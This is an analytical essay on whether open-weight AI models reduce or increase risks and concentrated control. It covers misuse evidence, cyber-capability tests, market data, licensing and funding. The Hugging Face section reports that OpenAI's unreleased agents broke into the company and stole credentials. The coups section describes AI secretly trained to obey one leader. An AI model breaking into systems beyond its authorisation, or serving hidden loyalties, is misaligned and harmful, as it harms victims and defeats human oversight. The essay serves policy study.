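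The clearest harm from open models so far is sexual abuse imagery, which is already widespread. Casper and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report* update both found that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. In July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, linked powerful open-weight models to "many misuse incidents" more generally.

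The evidence on hacking is more mixed. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted over 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026 and described open-source AI as a commodity among criminals. However, the count covers posts and advertisements rather than attacks, and Flashpoint sells security services. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* found that criminals wanted to run their own unrestricted models but still got better results from commercial ones. Lawfare reported that one hacker broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It concluded that open models were speeding up the work of expert attackers but could not run whole campaigns alone.

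These cases suggest that in early 2026 closed models, despite their safeguards, were at least as useful to hackers as open ones. But the cases are weak evidence that open models are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine their customers' activity, whereas nobody can monitor a model on a private server, so investigators will tend to find more misuse of closed models. And if criminals preferred closed models because they worked better, that preference may fade as open models improve.

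The absence of any known mass-casualty attack is even weaker evidence that open release is safe. Such attacks would be rare even if the danger were serious, and the most capable open models are only a few months old.

### LeCun's claim and recent tests

LeCun thinks the dangers are overstated, partly because having instructions for a weapon is different from building it. For cyberattacks, this distinction largely no longer holds, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself.

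The British and American governments tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in July 2026. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in.

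LeCun could cite other parts of the same assessment. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The best closed models reached step 28.5 on average. In a test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, they took full control in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also found that closed models were clearly better at the hardest long tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited the government tests and suggested that people might be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants.

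But open models don't stay behind for long. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Three months after K3's launch, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test. Open models also cost less to run. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

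LeCun's distinction still has some force in biology, because a model can't grow a virus. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that AI outperforms PhD-level experts on some tests of chemical and biological knowledge relevant to weapons. The scores aren't reassuring, but they don't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open models may now be approaching that model's capabilities. LeCun's general dismissal was easier to defend in 2023, but it now looks wrong about hacking and unproven about biology.

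### Whether open models help attackers or defenders

The advocates' best recent example is from Hugging Face, where AI agents broke into the company's systems over a weekend in July 2026, stole credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. The company needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before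 an attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The incident supports a narrower claim, that defenders benefited from an open model without needing the most powerful one. GLM-5.2 did the job despite being months behind the best closed models. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. Closed developers could approve trusted defenders in advance, although a small company might not get approval in time and would still have to send its data to someone else.

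OpenAI later reported that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and that the main one was an unreleased research prototype running without the company's usual safeguards. The attack did not come from an open model, and keeping a model's weights private does not prevent accidents inside the company that holds them.

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that broad access helps defenders. Dario Amodei replied a few days later that the opposite was at least as likely, giving biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

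Amodei's example is strong because defenders need more than intelligence. Even with a good model, a health ministry still has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, whereas a software company with the same model can find a flaw and send out a fix the same day. But he has not shown that any current open model gives attackers the ability he worries about, and he said testing should settle the question.

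In the same reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that criminals would ignore a ban on American businesses using them. He was more afraid that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and secret weights would be at least as useful to it as public ones. So he asked for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two would benefit Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors.

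### How safety researchers would limit concentrated power

Amodei's first fear is itself about concentrated control, and many safety researchers share it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone might seize power within a democracy. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that replaced those people might not refuse, particularly if someone had secretly trained them to obey one leader. The paper proposes independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules against AI helping with a coup, and access for several institutions so that no small group has exclusive use of the best systems.

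Safety researchers mostly want to divide control over powerful models without giving everyone the weights. The simplest proposal, Amodei's, would apply the same tests to open and closed models, wherever they came from, and exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. But in February 2026 the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Somebody would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

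Seger and colleagues proposed staged access, in which a developer first lets selected researchers and auditors examine a model, then widens access if they find no serious problem. Some could study it through a special service, and others could download the weights after an identity check. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating it. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious danger, but it gives defenders little time to repair their systems.

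Seger and colleagues also wanted the public to have a say in decisions about powerful models. They suggested that representative groups of citizens could deliberate on whether to release a model, and that AI companies could have democratically selected boards. They also recommended liability rules and, where the stakes were high enough, licensing.

Advocates of openness reply that all of this creates new gatekeepers. Jeremy Howard's objection to licensing applies here too, since companies and governments would keep the full models while everyone else waited for permission. Seger and colleagues foresaw part of the problem, warning that companies might favour researchers who served their commercial interests, and could steer supposedly independent research by choosing what to let outsiders see. They suggested letting a body that represented several groups, such as a government task force, make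 these choices instead. But that body would then control access, and a government could use it to reward friends or punish critics. The worry has a precedent, since Washington had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market only weeks before Amodei's reply.

A system with published criteria, several independent testers and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than one official's veto, but someone else could still withdraw most people's access. Open weights prevent this, but they also make it impossible to withdraw a model from someone who is using it to kill.

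## Does open release reduce concentrated control?

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it away from them. But control over AI also depends on who makes the chips, pays for the training, chooses the data, runs the servers and owns the apps, so a company could give away its weights and still be powerful in these other ways.

### Who controls each part of Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and agents that carry out long tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names most of the other companies involved.

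| Layer | Who controls it | What releasing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, whose chips can run the model | Users can choose among four American suppliers |
| Training money | Meta | Nothing |
| Data | Meta, which released no training data with the weights | Users can add their own data through fine-tuning |
| Weights | Anyone with a copy, within the limits of Meta's licence | Meta can't take copies back |
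| Hosting | Seven companies that sell access, and four sites that offer the download | Customers can switch hosts and keep the same model |
| Distribution | Meta in its own apps, other developers in theirs | Rivals can build products on the model but must find their own users |

Releasing the weights changed hosting the most. A customer who has a dispute with one host can get the same model from another or run it themselves. Meta says the model's 816 billion weights fit on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

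But the hosts and download sites are not all independent. Meta is a large investor in one of the hosts, Nebius (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026), and the payments company Stripe has agreed to buy another, OpenRouter. Three of the four download sites belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia announced in September that it would buy the fourth, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Hugging Face had rejected an investment from Nvidia months earlier, when, according to Gizmodo, its executives described neutrality as its strength. The main supplier of AI chips will now own the main library of open models, though Nvidia says the platform will stay open to everyone.

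### Why openness in one layer may not be enough

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in their first working paper on the subject that AI, unlike ordinary software, relies on costly resources held by a few large technology companies (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and West helps to lead the campaigning AI Now Institute. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the three examined models, data, labour, software tools and computing power separately.

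David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker accepted that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend an open model. But a start-up that builds on one usually still rents computing power from a large cloud company, which earns more as the start-up grows. Releasing free software tools can also benefit the company that made them. Engineers who learn PyTorch, a toolkit that Meta created, can start work at Meta with little retraining, and Meta can easily adopt what outsiders build with it. The three concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI.

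Advocates answer that even one open layer lets customers leave a vendor. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that open weights let people adopt AI without being tied to a particular vendor. Thomson Reuters, for example, moved document review from Claude to its own model, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The legal technology firm Harvey used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but built its latest model on Kimi K3 (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). When DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August, other hosts could still sell its models for less.

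Open release gives customers more bargaining power, but the gains go mainly to businesses with engineers. It gives nobody outside the developer a say in how the next model is trained, and cloud companies and chipmakers earn money whichever model the customer picks.

### How far open models are behind

Open models offer a better way out of relying on closed ones if they are nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026), who writes books on building language models, measured the gap in days. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A closed model had reached K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open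 model, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar estimates from its own index, with an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch is a research group that has built a mathematics test for OpenAI. It found longer lags in some areas, including six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

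The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

All these comparisons leave out models that closed developers have not released, such as the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The gap between the best open model and a leading laboratory's best internal one is therefore longer than any of these figures. A business that wants a cheaper assistant can ignore this gap, but it is the most important one for someone who fears that a small group will use advanced AI to seize power, because that group would be using a system nobody else had.

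### How much people use open models

Developers already use open models heavily but spend little on them. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives figures from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models. Open models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and a record 62% on 22 August. In June, they accounted for less than 4% of customers' spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. Anthropic's tokens therefore cost customers, on average, about 14 times as much as tokens from open models.

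Vercel's and OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they have chosen services that make it easy to switch models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used OpenRouter's data to show that eight of the service's ten most heavily used models in August were open.

The payments company Ramp tracks a different part of the market, the AI spending of its business customers. Nolan reported that in July only 6.1% of the customers buying AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. The platform figures probably understate the use of open models, since a company that runs free weights on its own servers doesn't pay such a platform.

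Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also surveyed developers. Of those who answered, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Projects built with open models reached the public 12 percentage points less often than those built with closed models. That finding is more persuasive than the usage figures because it is less favorable to the open AI that Mozilla campaigns for. Mozilla blames the gap on poor tools rather than weak models.

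None of these samples covers ordinary people's use of chatbots, which is LeCun's main concern. Many open models are available, but downloads are concentrated in a small share of them. The Open Source Initiative cites Hugging Face data showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the platform, account for nearly half of all downloads.

### How few releases are open source in the strict sense

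The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, published its strict definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the code, the weights and information about the data, and to let people use the system for any purpose (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the required information about data. Mozilla chose the 16, so the result is weak evidence about small academic models.

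The Initiative has an interest in defending its own definition, but the missing data does affect control. If a health ministry finds that an open model gives poor advice about malaria, it can fine-tune the model on better texts. But without knowing the training data, it can't easily tell what caused the fault or what else the same cause has affected.

A developer can meet a stricter standard. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. None of the 16 developers Mozilla checked has met this standard.

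### Meta's record as a donor

People who build on a company's open models also depend on the company to keep releasing them. Meta is the best test case because it promoted open release for longer than any other large American company and has changed its policy several times.

Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. It allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July, but companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. The licence also barred developers from using Llama's output to improve most other language models, a rule that Meta relaxed in 2024. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, excluded individuals and companies based in the European Union. These terms suited most small developers, but Meta decided who could use each model and could change the terms with the next release.

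That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed, though Zuckerberg said at its launch in April 2026 that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

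He kept that promise in August with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Hugging Face (2026) noted that it was released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

Meta did release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. But Meta attached its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many but not all developers use the model for free. By then Meta also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Two months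 earlier, Zuckerberg had warned that keeping powerful models private was the most dangerous course.

Developers who relied on Meta therefore went about 16 months without a major new open model, from Llama 4 to Glimmer. They kept their copies of Llama and could switch to models from other companies. Since December they have also had Ergo, which overtook Muse Spark Open as the best American open model within seven weeks. When several organizations release open models, a change of policy at one of them does less harm. But all the leading ones are companies, and each can stop releasing models openly when doing so no longer suits its business.

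### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the open alternatives come from China. Hugging Face found that in almost every month of 2026 up to August, a Chinese laboratory had the largest and most capable open model. On OpenRouter, seven of the eight open models in August's top ten were Chinese. Developers have built more than 151,000 models on Qwen alone, according to Constellation Research.

LeCun wants neither the United States nor China to dominate the world's AI. Chinese open models partly meet that goal. A bank in Brazil that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't send its customers' data to Alibaba, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off its copy. The bank also isn't limited to American suppliers.

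LeCun's worry about biased assistants still applies, however, because Alibaba's engineers shaped the views in Qwen's answers. Early results from Project Tapestry suggest that fine-tuning may not change those views much in ordinary use. Chinese companies can also change their policies, as Meta did. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba launched in September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's service.

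Europe has a competitor in the French company Mistral, which released the trillion-weight Large 4 in October. A French model, or a better Swiss one, would do more for LeCun's goal than another Chinese release. So far, open release has mostly reduced the world's dependence on American companies by giving it Chinese models to use instead.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Lawfare reported that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Both returned on 1 July. Nolan described the measure as a brief suspension of foreign access on national security grounds. A foreign company that had built its service on Fable 5 lost the model for almost three weeks through no fault of its own.

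If the company had been running a downloaded model on its own servers, the order would not have affected it. The company would also have kept the model if the developer had gone bankrupt, raised its prices or decided it no longer wanted the company as a customer. Open weights do remedy this kind of control, and no promise from a closed developer is an adequate substitute.

The protection has limits. A company that rents an open model from an American cloud provider can still lose access to it if the US government gives the provider a similar order. Constellation Research expects most businesses to use open models this way, because running them privately is hard. Even a company with its own servers will eventually need new chips, and the US government also controls their export. A company's own government can also forbid it to use the model.

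Downloaded weights could not have replaced what customers lost in June either. Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights, so the best substitute was an open model some months behind. Kimi K3's weights did not appear until late July. A government that acts before publication also has the same power over an open developer as over a closed one, because users will have no copies if it stops the release.

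### Who pays for open models

In July 2026 Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that open models deter investment in AI and eventually lead to the state providing it. A company that spends billions of dollars on training has to earn the money back by selling access. If someone else gives away a model that is nearly as good, customers will pay less, and investors may refuse to fund the next model. A government that still wanted advanced AI would then have to pay for it. If Ball is right, campaigning against concentrated control could leave the government in control of advanced AI.

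LeCun answered by citing PyTorch and Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Many companies pay engineers to improve both, because they need the software and make their money from something else. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, objected that frontier models cost far more.

Linux can also be improved gradually, because a programmer can contribute an afternoon's work and thousands of such improvements add up over the years. With a large AI model, somebody has to pay for most of the training run before anyone knows how good the model will be, and then pay again for its successor.

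Spending data from mid-2026 give Ball limited support. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. But he thought Fable 5 had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for the best model. It accounted for only 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic, since cheaper models were good enough for most work. If open models lower that limit, closed developers will find it harder to recover the cost of their largest models.

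The same problem is worse for open developers. DeepSeek earned about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but it still lost money and was seeking $7.4 billion from investors. Investors do not appear to have abandoned the market, but they presumably expect a return, and free downloads don't provide one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

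Some developers have made their licences less open. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). Nearly every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3. These fees may pay for the next model, and most companies can still download K3 for their own use. But the licence gives Moonshot back some of the control over hosting that it gave up by publishing the weights.

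LeCun's comparison works best for companies that profit from other products, as Nvidia does from chips and Amazon from cloud services. Such companies could keep funding open models for a long time, but Widder, Whittaker and West would point out that this strengthens the companies that already control chips and cloud services.

A government can fund a model without controlling it, as the Swiss consortium's published model shows. By releasing everything, the government gives up much of its power over the model. But no public body has yet paid for a fully open frontier model, and Tapestry, which hopes to spread the cost among many countries, is not yet ready to attempt one.
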